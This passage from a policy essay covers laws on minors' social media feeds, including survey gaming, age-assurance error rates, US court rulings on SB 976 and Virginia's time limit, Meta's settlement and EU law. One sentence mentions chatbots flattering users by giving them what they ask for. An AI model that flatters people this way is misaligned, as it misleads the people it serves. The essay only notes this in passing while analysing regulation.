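Second, a holdout group kept on last year's version shows only what has changed since then. If 30% of teenagers regretted their time on the feed last year and 30% still do, the two groups look the same and the company reports no harm. The holdout group has to receive a feed without an engagement target to reveal the target's effect. This would also supply much of the missing experiment on minors if the company assigned whole schools or groups of friends to the same version of the feed.

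### When a measure becomes a legal target

According to what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people who have to meet a number find ways to improve it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a product team whose past experiments showed that use after 7 days predicted use after 60 days. The team can raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, but the figure then no longer predicts use after 60 days.

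Survey results are easier to improve without making users better off. Suppose 20% of users regret their time on a product, and the survey response rate is 2% both for them and for everyone else. The company then moves the survey to just after a funny video, and the response rate falls to 1.5% among those with regrets but stays at 2% among the rest. Reported regret drops from 20% to 15.8% (0.3 ÷ 1.9), although nobody is any happier. This 4.2-point drop is more than eight times the half-point change that required 102,000 answers to detect, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

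Holdouts can also be manipulated. Moehring and colleagues point out that a company could neglect the models that serve the frozen group, which would make the current product look better by comparison. It could also judge its teams by one set of metrics and publish another.

A regulator can make wellbeing surveys harder for companies to manipulate by setting the wording of the question and when it appears, requiring that respondents be chosen at random, and making companies report response rates. It can check the results against surveys that reach teenagers without the companies' help. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey users about their experiences on several platforms.

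If a company is fined whenever regret exceeds 20%, it will try to lower that figure by changing the survey as well as the product. If studying wellbeing is voluntary, the safest choice is not to study it, because only companies that do can get bad results, as Meta's experience with its internal research in court has shown. The law should therefore require every large service to measure wellbeing, and fine those that fail to do so, falsify the results or release changes that break the guardrail. A high level of regret should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic fine.

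### Who should choose the measure

*Better Feeds* would let each platform decide how to measure long-term value, partly because US free speech law limits what the government can compel companies to publish. There are also practical reasons for this, since regret means something different on a messaging app than in a game, and engineers know their product better than officials do.

The drawback is that whoever chooses the question has a lot of influence over the answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms have tested different wordings to find questions whose answers agree with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. That use was benign, but a company could search in the same way for a wellbeing question on which more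 watch time never lowers the score.

The regulator could reasonably set two or three core questions, with advice from researchers and teenagers, and let companies add their own. The core questions should stay the same for several years so that the results are comparable. The regulator could rotate some of the others to make it harder to design a product around them.

It should also decide which groups to examine separately, because averages can hide harm. Suppose a fifth of teenagers are heavy users, and 40% of them report regret, compared with 15% of the rest. The overall figure is 20%. If a change raises regret to 45% among heavy users and lowers it to 13.75% among the others, the overall figure stays at 20% and the guardrail does not trigger. Checking heavy users separately requires collecting more answers, but the rule is mainly for them.

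Whether minors' own answers should decide is a harder question. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child entitles children to have their views given due weight, in line with their age and maturity. Minors are also the best source on their own regret, since neither a parent nor an engineer can know whether a 15-year-old was glad of the hour she spent watching volleyball. If adults decide for her, they may treat time with online friends as wasted because they would not enjoy it themselves.

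Young users' own accounts of their wellbeing can be misleading. Some teenagers do not recognise what is harming them, and compulsive users may play down the problem. The youngest children cannot reliably answer questions about their habits. A company could also win users' approval by giving them more of whatever they ask for, as chatbots do when they flatter people.

The fairest solution is to let minors' answers block a change but not excuse one. If more teenagers report regret after a change, the company should have to withdraw it, even if its experts consider the product healthy. If teenagers say they are happy with a feed that keeps many of them up until 2 a.m. on school nights, the limit on night-time use should still apply. For children under about 11, the rule would have to rely on night-time use and what parents and teachers observe.

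## Establishing which users are minors

A rule for minors does not protect a 14-year-old whose account lists her age as 30. To apply the rule, a company needs age assurance, any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. No method is always right, so the law must also specify how companies treat users whose age they do not know.

### What triggers the duty

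| Trigger | Treatment of a user of unknown age | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge that the user is a minor | As an adult | California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Knowledge or reasonable belief | Depends on what the company should have noticed | Kids Online Safety Act | Bill, reintroduced in May 2025 |
| None: protection applies until the company establishes that the user is an adult | As a minor | New York's SAFE for Kids Act; EU KIDS Act | Takes effect on 25 January 2027; proposed on 17 September 2026 |

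Under an actual-knowledge standard, a company benefits from not checking whether its users are minors. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports Béjar's testimony that Meta had some of the world's most sophisticated tools for detecting fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking users it suspected of being under 13.

Under a reasonable-belief standard, a company is also responsible for minors it should have recognised, such as a girl who posts pictures of her eighth-grade graduation. The regulator then has to argue after the event about whether the company should have recognised individual users as minors, and a company that collects little data about its users will see few signs of their age.

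Default protection solves both problems, but adults then have to prove their age or accept the minors' version. The KIDS Act also has separate rules for under-13s and for 13- and 14-year-olds, as LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Providers would therefore have to tell users apart at 13, 15 and 18, and age estimates are least reliable for users close to a limit.

The phrase "actual knowledge" also appears in California's SB 976, with the opposite effect. According to the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from 1 January 2027 the law's parental-consent rule applies unless the company has actual knowledge, or reasonably determines, that the user is *not* a minor. Anyone who copies the phrase should check whether the company has to know that a user is a minor or that a user is not.

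### The wording in New York and California

From 25 January 2027, a platform in New York may provide a personalised feed without parental consent only if a certified method has shown that the user is an adult. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes three permitted categories of method. Estimation analyses a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example from a selfie. Inference uses other information, such as a validated email address or activity on the platform. Verification uses an identity document or official record.

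New York's rules limit the share of minors an age assurance method may mistake for adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the limits as 0.1% for children up to 7, 1% from 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. An accredited third party must test each method every year.

These rates exclude "inconclusive age assurance outcomes", which creates a possible loophole. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* notes that a platform may presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor. Software that answers "inconclusive" for every doubtful 17-year-old would have a lower measured error rate while allowing more of them to be treated as adults. Inside Privacy reports that certification measures how often results are inconclusive,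 so the attorney general could detect this, but outsiders could not because the rules do not require anyone to publish the certification reports.

California's approach is less numerical. Its draft regulations of 15 May 2026 require methods to be "reasonably effective", "testable" and able to perform with "measurable consistency". Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) lists what would not be reasonable, including relying on a user's own statement that they are an adult or on a payment method that minors can also use. Unlike New York, California would make companies publish a report on how well their checks identify minors.

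The duty in the statute may start before the regulations that explain it. According to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), the department was still reviewing comments in late November, and another state office then has 30 working days to examine the final text.

### Methods and their error rates

**Self-declaration** is cheap and collects almost no data, but it misses minors who claim to be adults. Ofcom, the British regulator, reported in 2024 that 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds had told social media services they were 18 or over. A user's claim to be a minor is much more reliable, at least for a rule on feeds, because few adults would lie to get a less engaging feed.

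**Documents** show a date of birth accurately but do not prove who is holding them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) quotes a parent who described children searching the house for wallets containing their parents' IDs. Documents also work better for a limit of 18 than for a limit of 16, such as the one in California's AB 1709, because many 16-year-olds have neither a driving licence nor a passport.

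**Face estimation** guesses an age from a selfie or short video. In early results from Australia's government-funded trial, reported in June 2025, face scans came within 18 months of school students' true ages in 85% of cases. The games platform Roblox, which began requiring age checks for chat worldwide in January 2026, cites an outside test in which its supplier's software was wrong by 1.4 years on average for users under 18. Errors of this size can still misclassify users close to 18.

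**Behavioural estimation** estimates age from what people do on the service. Meta analyses visual clues in photos and videos, along with text and interactions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI introduced a similar system for ChatGPT in January 2026, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults.

**A signal from the operating system** gives every app the user's age bracket, based on an age the family enters once, when setting up the phone. Illinois takes this approach in HB 5511, which became law on 31 July 2026, according to AVPA's *State laws for social media* (2026). California's version, AB 1043, starts on 1 January 2027 with brackets for under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that California only asks the account holder to "indicate"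 an age, whereas Utah's app-store law, with a start date of 6 May 2026, requires verification. California's signal will probably be accurate for a 9-year-old whose mother sets up the phone, but much less so for a 16-year-old who buys a used one.

Tests also tend to miss deliberate evasion. According to LaCasse, Australia's eSafety Commissioner found in August 2026 that teenagers were getting round the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s fairly easily.

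### What the errors mean for users

Suppose a service has 1 million users who are minors and 9 million who are adults. Its age check misses 8% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, which leaves 80,000 minors unprotected and restricts 450,000 adults. Although the check is right for about 95% of users, about a third of the people it treats as minors are adults, because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

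The company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If it uses face estimation, it chooses a cut-off age and treats everyone who appears younger as a minor. The middle row below shows the check just described, and the other two rows show invented but plausible results for the same software.

| Cut-off (estimated age) | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors unprotected | Adults restricted |
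|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22% | 2.5% | 220,000 | 225,000 |
| 20 | 8% | 5% | 80,000 | 450,000 |
| 22 | 2% | 9% | 20,000 | 810,000 |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 20 protects another 140,000 minors and restricts another 225,000 adults, or 1.6 adults for each minor. Going from 20 to 22 protects only 60,000 more minors and restricts 360,000 more adults, or 6 for each minor. The acceptable number of restricted adults depends on the restriction. A chronological feed that an adult can change by showing a document is a small burden, and losing access at midnight is a larger one.

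Young adults bear most of this burden. The next table shows the share of each age group that the software would class as adult, assuming that it is as accurate as Roblox reports and that its errors follow a bell curve and are equally large at every age.

| True age | Cut-off 18 | Cut-off 20 | New York's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 | 5% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 16 | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| 17 | 39% | 8% | 15% |
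| 18 | 61% | 20% | none |
| 19 | 80% | 39% | none |

With a cut-off of 18, the software exceeds New York's limit for each of the three groups of minors. Raising the cut-off to 20 brings it within all three limits, but it then treats 80% of 18-year-olds and 61% of 19-year-olds as minors. Real errors are less regular and can differ by sex and skin colour. Still, a company that relies on face scans will need a second method for people in their late teens and early twenties.

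New York sets no limit on the share of adults that a method may wrongly flag as minors. KGI objects that this encourages companies to choose methods that turn adults away, and recommends one limit for minors mistaken for adults and another for adults mistaken for minors. The law could set the limit for adults separately for 18- to 21-year-olds, because an average over all adults would hide the error rate for that group.

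### The targets in Meta's settlement

Meta's settlement with the states contains similar limits. It took effect on 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land, and Meta has a year from then to check the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states and territories. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, reproduces the maximum share of minors that each method may classify as adults.

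| Method | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | 3% | 10% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own, first stage | 7% | 14% | August 2027 |
| Meta's own, second stage | 5% | 10% | August 2028 |

If the million minors in the example are spread evenly from 13 to 17, a commercial method that just meets its target misses 58,000 of them. Meta's method may miss 98,000 in the first stage and 70,000 in the second. New York's limits would allow a method to miss 56,000.

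Meta must have its methods tested every year, with regular outside audits. Béjar, who criticised much of the settlement, called this part "reasonably good" because it measures "effectiveness, not effort". However, the targets exclude circumvention, so a boy who passes the check with his older brother's face does not count as an error. The settlement deals with circumvention separately by limiting repeated attempts and requiring Meta to look for adult accounts that behave like teenagers' accounts.

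A combination of methods may also exceed an error limit that each method meets. Suppose a 16-year-old who fails one check can try a second, each check wrongly passes 10% of 16-year-olds, and their errors are independent. Then 19% get through (1 − 0.9²), although both methods meet the target. KGI therefore recommends testing the whole system as well as its parts.

As in New York, the settlement does not limit how many adults Meta may misclassify. Misclassified adults have a right to appeal and to a "timely" decision, but the settlement does not specify a number of days. New users whom Meta has not assessed within 14 days count as teenagers, though those who gave an adult age get separate protections.

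### The privacy objection

To find the 1 million minors in the example, the company has to assess all 10 million users. The technology industry group CCIA Europe warned that collecting age and identity data at the scale of the KIDS Act would create "an attractive target for cybercriminals", LaCasse reports. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier handling age-related appeals had exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

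When a company estimates age from behaviour, a rule meant to stop it from studying what teenagers watch gives it a reason to study what all its users watch. EFF makes this complaint about Meta's settlement, which it says requires the company to collect, analyse and retain more information about teenagers and to monitor activity on adult accounts.

The paradox is less of a problem for teenagers the company has already identified. The company can record that a user is a minor and when she turns 18, then stop estimating her age. It mainly needs to keep monitoring accounts classed as adult, and most of these already have personalised feeds that use the same behavioural data. But adults who have chosen a feed without profiling would be profiled again for the age check.

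Privacy advocates who support feed laws have proposed ways to limit the damage. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) recommend that companies use information they already hold before asking for more. For example, an account over ten years old would count as proof of adulthood. This is nearly always a safe assumption, since even a child who joined at 8 would now be 18, but it does not help with new accounts.

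EPIC also wants every company to offer a cryptographic method such as a zero-knowledge proof. An organization that has checked the user's date of birth issues a digital credential to her phone. When a platform requests proof of age, the phone proves that the credential meets the condition "18 or over" without disclosing her name or birth date. The EU is developing an open-source tool for privacy-preserving checks, which the Commission expected to release by the end of 2026. This method protects the user's data well, but somebody still has to check a document first, and an adult can lend a teenager an unlocked phone.

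Another answer is to strictly limit reuse of the data, though this can lead to more checks. California's draft would let companies use age data only to comply with its age-assurance requirement, while the statute also allows use for complying with "another applicable law". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that companies might have to check the same person again for each law. It would be better to let them reuse the result, "adult" or "minor", and require them to delete the selfie or document at once. Where companies estimate age from behaviour, the rule should also keep the age model separate from the recommender system, so that the estimate cannot be used for ranking.

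### Applying the rule to everyone

A legislature can avoid much of this by protecting users of all ages. EPIC (2025) proposed a version for New York in which platforms would switch off personalised feeds and night-time notifications for everyone. Platforms would check the age only of people who ask to turn them back on, so users could read and post without proving their age.

If 40% of users in the example asked for the personalised feed, the company would check 4 million people instead of 10 million. At the same error rates, it would wrongly refuse 180,000 adults instead of 450,000 and leave 32,000 minors unprotected instead of 80,000. The 32,000 figure is probably too low, because minors who ask for the feed are likely to include the most determined. As with the KIDS Act's default settings, the rule would also have to limit prompts to switch the feed on.

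A rule could go further and ban engagement targets for users of all ages, with no exceptions. This would cover every minor without requiring companies to estimate ages from selfies. The evidence would support such a ban at least as well as a rule for minors, since most of the experiments on self-control and ranking were done on adults. But adults have a stronger claim to decide how to spend their time, and a legislature cannot justify regulating their feeds as child protection, either politically or in a free-speech case.

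Whether a rule should also cover adults therefore depends on what they would lose. If staff may no longer count extra minutes as a success, adults keep their personalised feeds and every feature they use. A ban on using personal data would give 9 million adults a feed many of them do not want in order to protect 1 million minors, so a default that adults can change fits better. A two-hour limit or a midnight lockout would be hard to impose on adults, so these are the rules that require age checks.

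## Drafting a rule that survives a court challenge

In the United States, companies and trade groups often challenge rules on minors' feeds or hours of use before they have changed any product. In spring 2026, National Law Review listed ten states that had faced lawsuits over their social media laws for minors. Judges had blocked or delayed most of those laws at some point. Appeals courts have since ruled for three of the ten states: Ohio, Florida and Georgia.

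The challengers rely mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. They mainly argue that a company is speaking when its software selects what to show a teenager. If courts agree, a state has to justify its rule under a demanding test; otherwise, a feed rule is ordinary product regulation, like a rule on car seats.

### What the Supreme Court left open

The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts because legislators believed the platforms suppressed conservative views. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had considered mainly the biggest platforms' feeds, not everything the laws covered.

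The majority also said that a platform makes expressive choices when it removes, labels or demotes posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not override those choices to get what it considers a better balance of views. But the Court expressly did not deal with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett likewise questioned whether the same protection covers software that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

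The First Amendment protects a platform's decision to demote racist posts, but *Moody* does not settle whether it also protects a decision to show a girl more dieting videos because she paused on one.

### Levels of scrutiny

Courts review laws more or less strictly depending on how they affect speech. California's SB 976, which requires a parent's consent for personalised feeds, has provisions that fall under each level of review.

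| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Example from SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Hiding like counts from minors |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts speech whatever its content | An important interest, and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary | Making minors' accounts private by default |
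| Rational basis | The law does not restrict protected speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose | Restricting personalised feeds, if they are not speech |

The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. Few laws survive strict scrutiny and few fail rational-basis review, while laws under intermediate scrutiny may be upheld or struck down.

### The cases and where they stand

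| Law | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | Personalised feeds without parental consent, under 18 | Enforceable; the companies have appealed |
| California, SB 976 | Like counts; notifications at night and in school hours | Blocked |
| California, AB 1709 | Personalised feeds and autoplay, under 16 | Three lawsuits filed on 4 November 2026 |
| Virginia, SB 854 | More than one hour a day per app without parental consent, under 16 | Blocked; appeal argued on 28 October 2026 |
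| Ohio | Accounts without parental consent, under 16 | Appeals court ruled for the state in June 2026 |
| Florida and Georgia | Accounts for younger teenagers and children | Appeals court ruled for both states in October 2026 |

NetChoice sued over California's SB 976 before the law took effect. In December 2024 the trial judge, Edward Davila, blocked its limits on notifications and its requirement that services publish how many minors use them, and California did not appeal. The notification limits covered only services with personalised feeds, so a sports site could still have sent a child the same alert at midnight.

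NetChoice appealed over the parts of the law that Davila had left in place. Nelson (2025), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote the opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The restriction on feeds survived because NetChoice had challenged the law "on its face", meaning for every service covered. It therefore had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. NetChoice had described how YouTube, Facebook and Instagram work, but the law may cover thousands of services, and the opinion mentions chess.com and Airbnb as possible examples. NetChoice also could not argue the case on behalf of individual members, because each company's algorithm is different and the court would need evidence about each one.

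The court struck down the ban on like counts. The ban let a platform show a minor a post but not how many people had liked it, so it depended on what the platform said about the post. That made it content-based, and Nelson found less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary filters and educating families. The rule making accounts private by default survived intermediate scrutiny because it applies to posts on any subject. The challenge to the age-check requirement was premature because that requirement doesn't take effect until 2027.

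**SB 976 in 2026.** Meta, TikTok and Google then filed their own suits, with evidence about their own systems, on 13 November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*, 2025). On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rules (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

Each company had argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the companies decide only that a feed should be interesting, then use predictions from the user's history to select the posts. A platform that shows someone a series of cat videos, for example, is not expressing a view on cats. He called the resulting feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

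The companies pointed out that people design these systems and choose their objectives, such as maximising engagement. Davila answered that setting such an objective is not in itself an expressive message. This part of the ruling matters most for a rule on engagement targets, because it concerns what the company aims for as well as the data it uses.

He also rejected the claim that moderation and personalisation are inseparable. He found that each company's system removes or demotes posts under written community standards in one set of steps and ranks the remaining posts in another. SB 976 regulates only the ranking, which uses predictions such as the chance that a user will like a post or finish a video.

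The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further facts could change the outcome. On 21 August he refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). Meta told the Ninth Circuit that it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" without quick relief (MediaPost, *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions*, 2026). California responded on 6 October that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children in many ways (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

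The same companies challenged California's newer law, AB 1709, on 4 November 2026. According to the Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026), Google emphasises parents' choice, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the need to redesign its product for younger users. Google and Meta filed in northern California and TikTok in central California, so judges could reach different conclusions until the Ninth Circuit decides.

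EPIC, which supported California in the earlier case, describes the suits as mostly repeating arguments that failed in August (*Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*). That seems fair for the claim about editorial choice. But AB 1709 has no parental opt-out, and the companies have added a claim based on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Google argues that Section 230 overrides California's restrictions on feeds and autoplay.

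Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes an assumed trade-off between the two defences, in which a platform that adds something of its own to users' posts has less protection under Section 230 but more under the First Amendment. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it from a lawsuit over a 10-year-old's death. If other courts follow that ruling on Section 230 and Davila's on free speech, companies could lose both defences.

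Virginia's SB 854, which sets a default one-hour limit on minors' social media use, took effect on 1 January 2026. On 27 February, a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement in *NetChoice v. Jones*, finding that NetChoice would probably win on free-speech grounds (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). The state maintains that social media is addictive and harmful to children. NetChoice argues that the limit cuts minors off from "core First Amendment activities" on many sites, according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Battles Virginia Over Social Media Time Limits* (2026).

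On 24 August, a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit refused to let Virginia enforce the limit during its appeal (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). When the court heard the appeal in October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would keep it blocked (Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*).

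SB 976 also has a default one-hour limit that a parent can change, and Davila left it in force. California's limit applies only to the personalised feed, so a 15-year-old who has reached it can still search, read posts from accounts she follows and write her own. In Virginia, the limit covers her whole use of the app, so a long chess lesson or church service that she chose herself could use up the hour.

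The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis object that the majority relied on selected horror stories and ignored evidence that the effects on children are more complicated. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its restrictions in October (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*). It also rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's law for under-16s (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026).

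All three laws restrict who may open an account, which limits speech more than a rule on how a company orders posts. Feed rules should therefore be easier to defend in those states. If the Fourth Circuit rules against Virginia, the Supreme Court will have more reason to step in. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent while a lawsuit against it continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

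### Product design or access to speech

The states' best argument is that an engagement target doesn't depend on what a post says. Software that ranks by predicted watch time treats a sermon, a prank and a makeup tutorial alike, and the company would show more of any of them if people watched longer. EPIC (2026) calls the decision to add features that maximise engagement "content-agnostic". A feed rule also leaves every post available to minors who search for it or follow its author.

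The companies answer that editors have always tried to choose what their readers will like. A magazine that studies its readers and then prints more about football is still speaking, and it is unclear why the result should differ when software studies them instead. The companies also rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using prescription records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. Davila distinguished that case because a sales pitch is plainly speech, whereas a personalised feed can contain anything.

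In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) argues that the ruling makes it harder for minors to see lawful content they seem to enjoy. Minors who depend on search will miss some of it. This loss is real, but it is much smaller than losing the whole app after an hour, because the content remains available.

The mirror comparison is the weakest part of Davila's reasoning. Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted values that ran slightly against users' own, whereas a mirror would reflect users' values. Companies also choose how much weight to give each predicted reaction, and could call these choices editorial judgement. A state could reply that they are commercial choices about which reactions to provoke, made without any particular post in mind.

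I think the states have the stronger argument when a feed is based on users' behaviour, but the Ninth Circuit could easily disagree. A legislature should therefore write its feed rule to survive intermediate scrutiny, even if it expects courts not to apply that standard.

The reasoning about feeds also helps little with chatbots, which generate their own replies. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. That question remains open, and a rule on how companies train chatbots will probably be easier to defend than one that restricts their output.

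### Drafting choices that matter

**Content neutrality.** As the like-count rule shows, a design rule can easily become a rule about a message. A ban on counting minutes of use in a product's favour avoids this because it applies whatever the content is about. Exemptions are riskier. The Ninth Circuit accepted SB 976's exemption for shopping and review sites but called it a close question, and exemptions for news or educational videos would be more likely to be struck down.

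The model clause for feeds has the same problem in paragraph 7(a), which lets companies use implicit signals to reduce exposure to harms on a regulator's list. If the list names subjects such as dieting, a court could conclude that the state is deciding which topics a platform may demote. An American version should exempt moderation under the company's own written standards, as SB 976 does. This exemption would be easier to abuse, so the text should require that the standards apply to all minors and do not depend on how long anyone watches.

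The legislature's findings should also describe design features and compulsive use. If the findings focus on posts about eating disorders, the companies will quote that language as proof that the law targets content.

Forbidding a company to rank by watch time is probably legally safer than telling it what to rank by instead. A duty to favour "high-quality" or "educational" posts would require the company to express the state's preferences, which is what the Court objected to in *Moody*.

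Even the prohibition is largely untested. Davila upheld a limit on data, whereas paragraph 4(a) of the model clause limits a company's reasons for choosing a ranking method. Courts would surely strike down a law that barred newspaper editors from considering sales when choosing a front page. A state would have to persuade courts that choosing an algorithm is different because no person is choosing the individual stories. The limits on aims and on signals should therefore be in separate sections, so that if a court strikes down one, the other can remain in force.

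A law is more likely to survive in part if it has a severability clause, which asks courts to keep the valid provisions when they strike down others. SB 976 has one, and the Ninth Circuit removed the like-count rule but left the rest in place.

**Parental consent.** A parental opt-out makes a rule less restrictive, and Google's main argument against AB 1709 is that it lacks one. But an opt-out does not guarantee that a rule will survive, as Virginia's law, which has one, shows. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and doubted that a state may require parental consent before companies provide children with protected speech. A rule should therefore require consent only for a particular design feature and leave the speech itself available without it.

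A narrow definition can help a rule survive a vagueness challenge. NetChoice argued that "addictive feed" was too vague, but it lost because the law defines the term by the information used to select posts, so nobody has to decide what is addictive. Florida's law relies partly on a measurable threshold. Among other conditions, it covers platforms where at least 10% of daily users under 16 spend two hours or more a day. A phrase like "excessive use" would need a similar definition.

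A rule can also be too narrow. The notification limit failed partly because it left out services that send the same kind of alert, so a rule should cover every product that uses the restricted feature in a similar way. Broad coverage helped California in 2025 because it made the law harder to challenge as a whole, but a company can still challenge the law as it applies to its own product.

**Evidence of harm.** The August ruling hardly depended on evidence of harm, because Davila found no protected speech that California had to justify restricting. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it, and strict scrutiny requires more. The Court in *Brown* dismissed studies that found only a correlation between violent games and aggression, and most of the evidence on social media and minors' wellbeing is also correlational.

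Time limits are the hardest to defend in court, because they burden speech the most and total screen time has the weakest link to harm. Rules against features that encourage compulsive use have better support, and rules against giving staff goals for how many minutes minors spend on a product restrict hardly any speech. A legislature can strengthen its case by citing specific evidence for each provision and recording why milder options, such as voluntary settings, did not work. For example, it could point to the evidence that hardly any teenagers turned on Instagram's features for limiting excessive use.

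### Why a settlement can go further

Meta agreed in August 2026 to hide like counts from teenagers by default, although the Ninth Circuit had found that a law requiring this was probably unconstitutional. Meta also accepted a two-hour daily limit while Virginia's one-hour limit was blocked.

A company may limit its own speech, and it may promise to do so to settle a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a judge may approve a settlement that goes further than the judge could have ordered after a trial. Teenagers who dislike the limits have little recourse, because the First Amendment does not require Meta to show them anything.

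The states' bargaining power came from claims about consumer protection and product design. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal on Section 230 without deciding whether the law protected the company, which let about 2,400 suits proceed. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that four states were demanding $1.4 trillion at the trial due to start that month. Under that pressure, Meta may have seen a limit of two hours a day for teenagers as a small concession.

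A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and the parties negotiate it in private, without the hearings and votes that a statute requires. A state also needs a credible lawsuit to obtain one. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of legal action to coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A state that sued a small games studio on weak grounds to obtain a time limit would risk violating that rule.

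### The questions under EU law

EU courts would decide whether a rule's limits on rights are justified, without spending years on whether a feed is speech. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8), and the rights of the child (Article 24). Article 24 also makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. Under Article 52, a law may limit most of these rights if the limit has a clear legal basis, respects the core of the right and is proportionate. A proportionate limit must be able to achieve its purpose, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits.

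In November 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to its status as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. Amazon had objected, among other things, to having to offer users an option for recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The court accepted that the Act's duties can burden a company's freedom to conduct its business but found the burden justified. Protecting children should be at least as strong a justification as the one the court accepted.

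The KIDS Act, if adopted, would be easiest to challenge on whether its restrictions are necessary. Companies could argue that switching implicit signals off by default protects minors almost as well as a permanent ban, and that a one-hour limit for 13- and 14-year-olds is excessive if autoplay and streaks are already gone. Both sides could cite Article 24, because children have an interest in information and friendships as well as in sleep. Age checks could face the objection that they cover every adult in order to find minors. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a law on storing phone and internet records, partly because it covered practically everyone without distinction.

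The principle of legal certainty requires that companies be able to foresee what a rule demands of them. The term "excessive use" is vulnerable to challenge on this ground too, although EU courts accept broad terms if a professional business can work out their meaning with advice. Guidelines with worked examples would help companies interpret the term.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state generally can't impose broad duties on platforms based in another member state, and many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. A rule on feeds is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge if the EU passes it than if a national parliament does.

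Timing also favours EU legislators. In the US, companies often get a law blocked before it takes effect. In the EU, a company usually cannot challenge a legislative act directly, so it has to wait for a decision against it or raise the issue in a national court. In the meantime, the law normally stays in force and the company has to comply.

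## Checking whether a company complies

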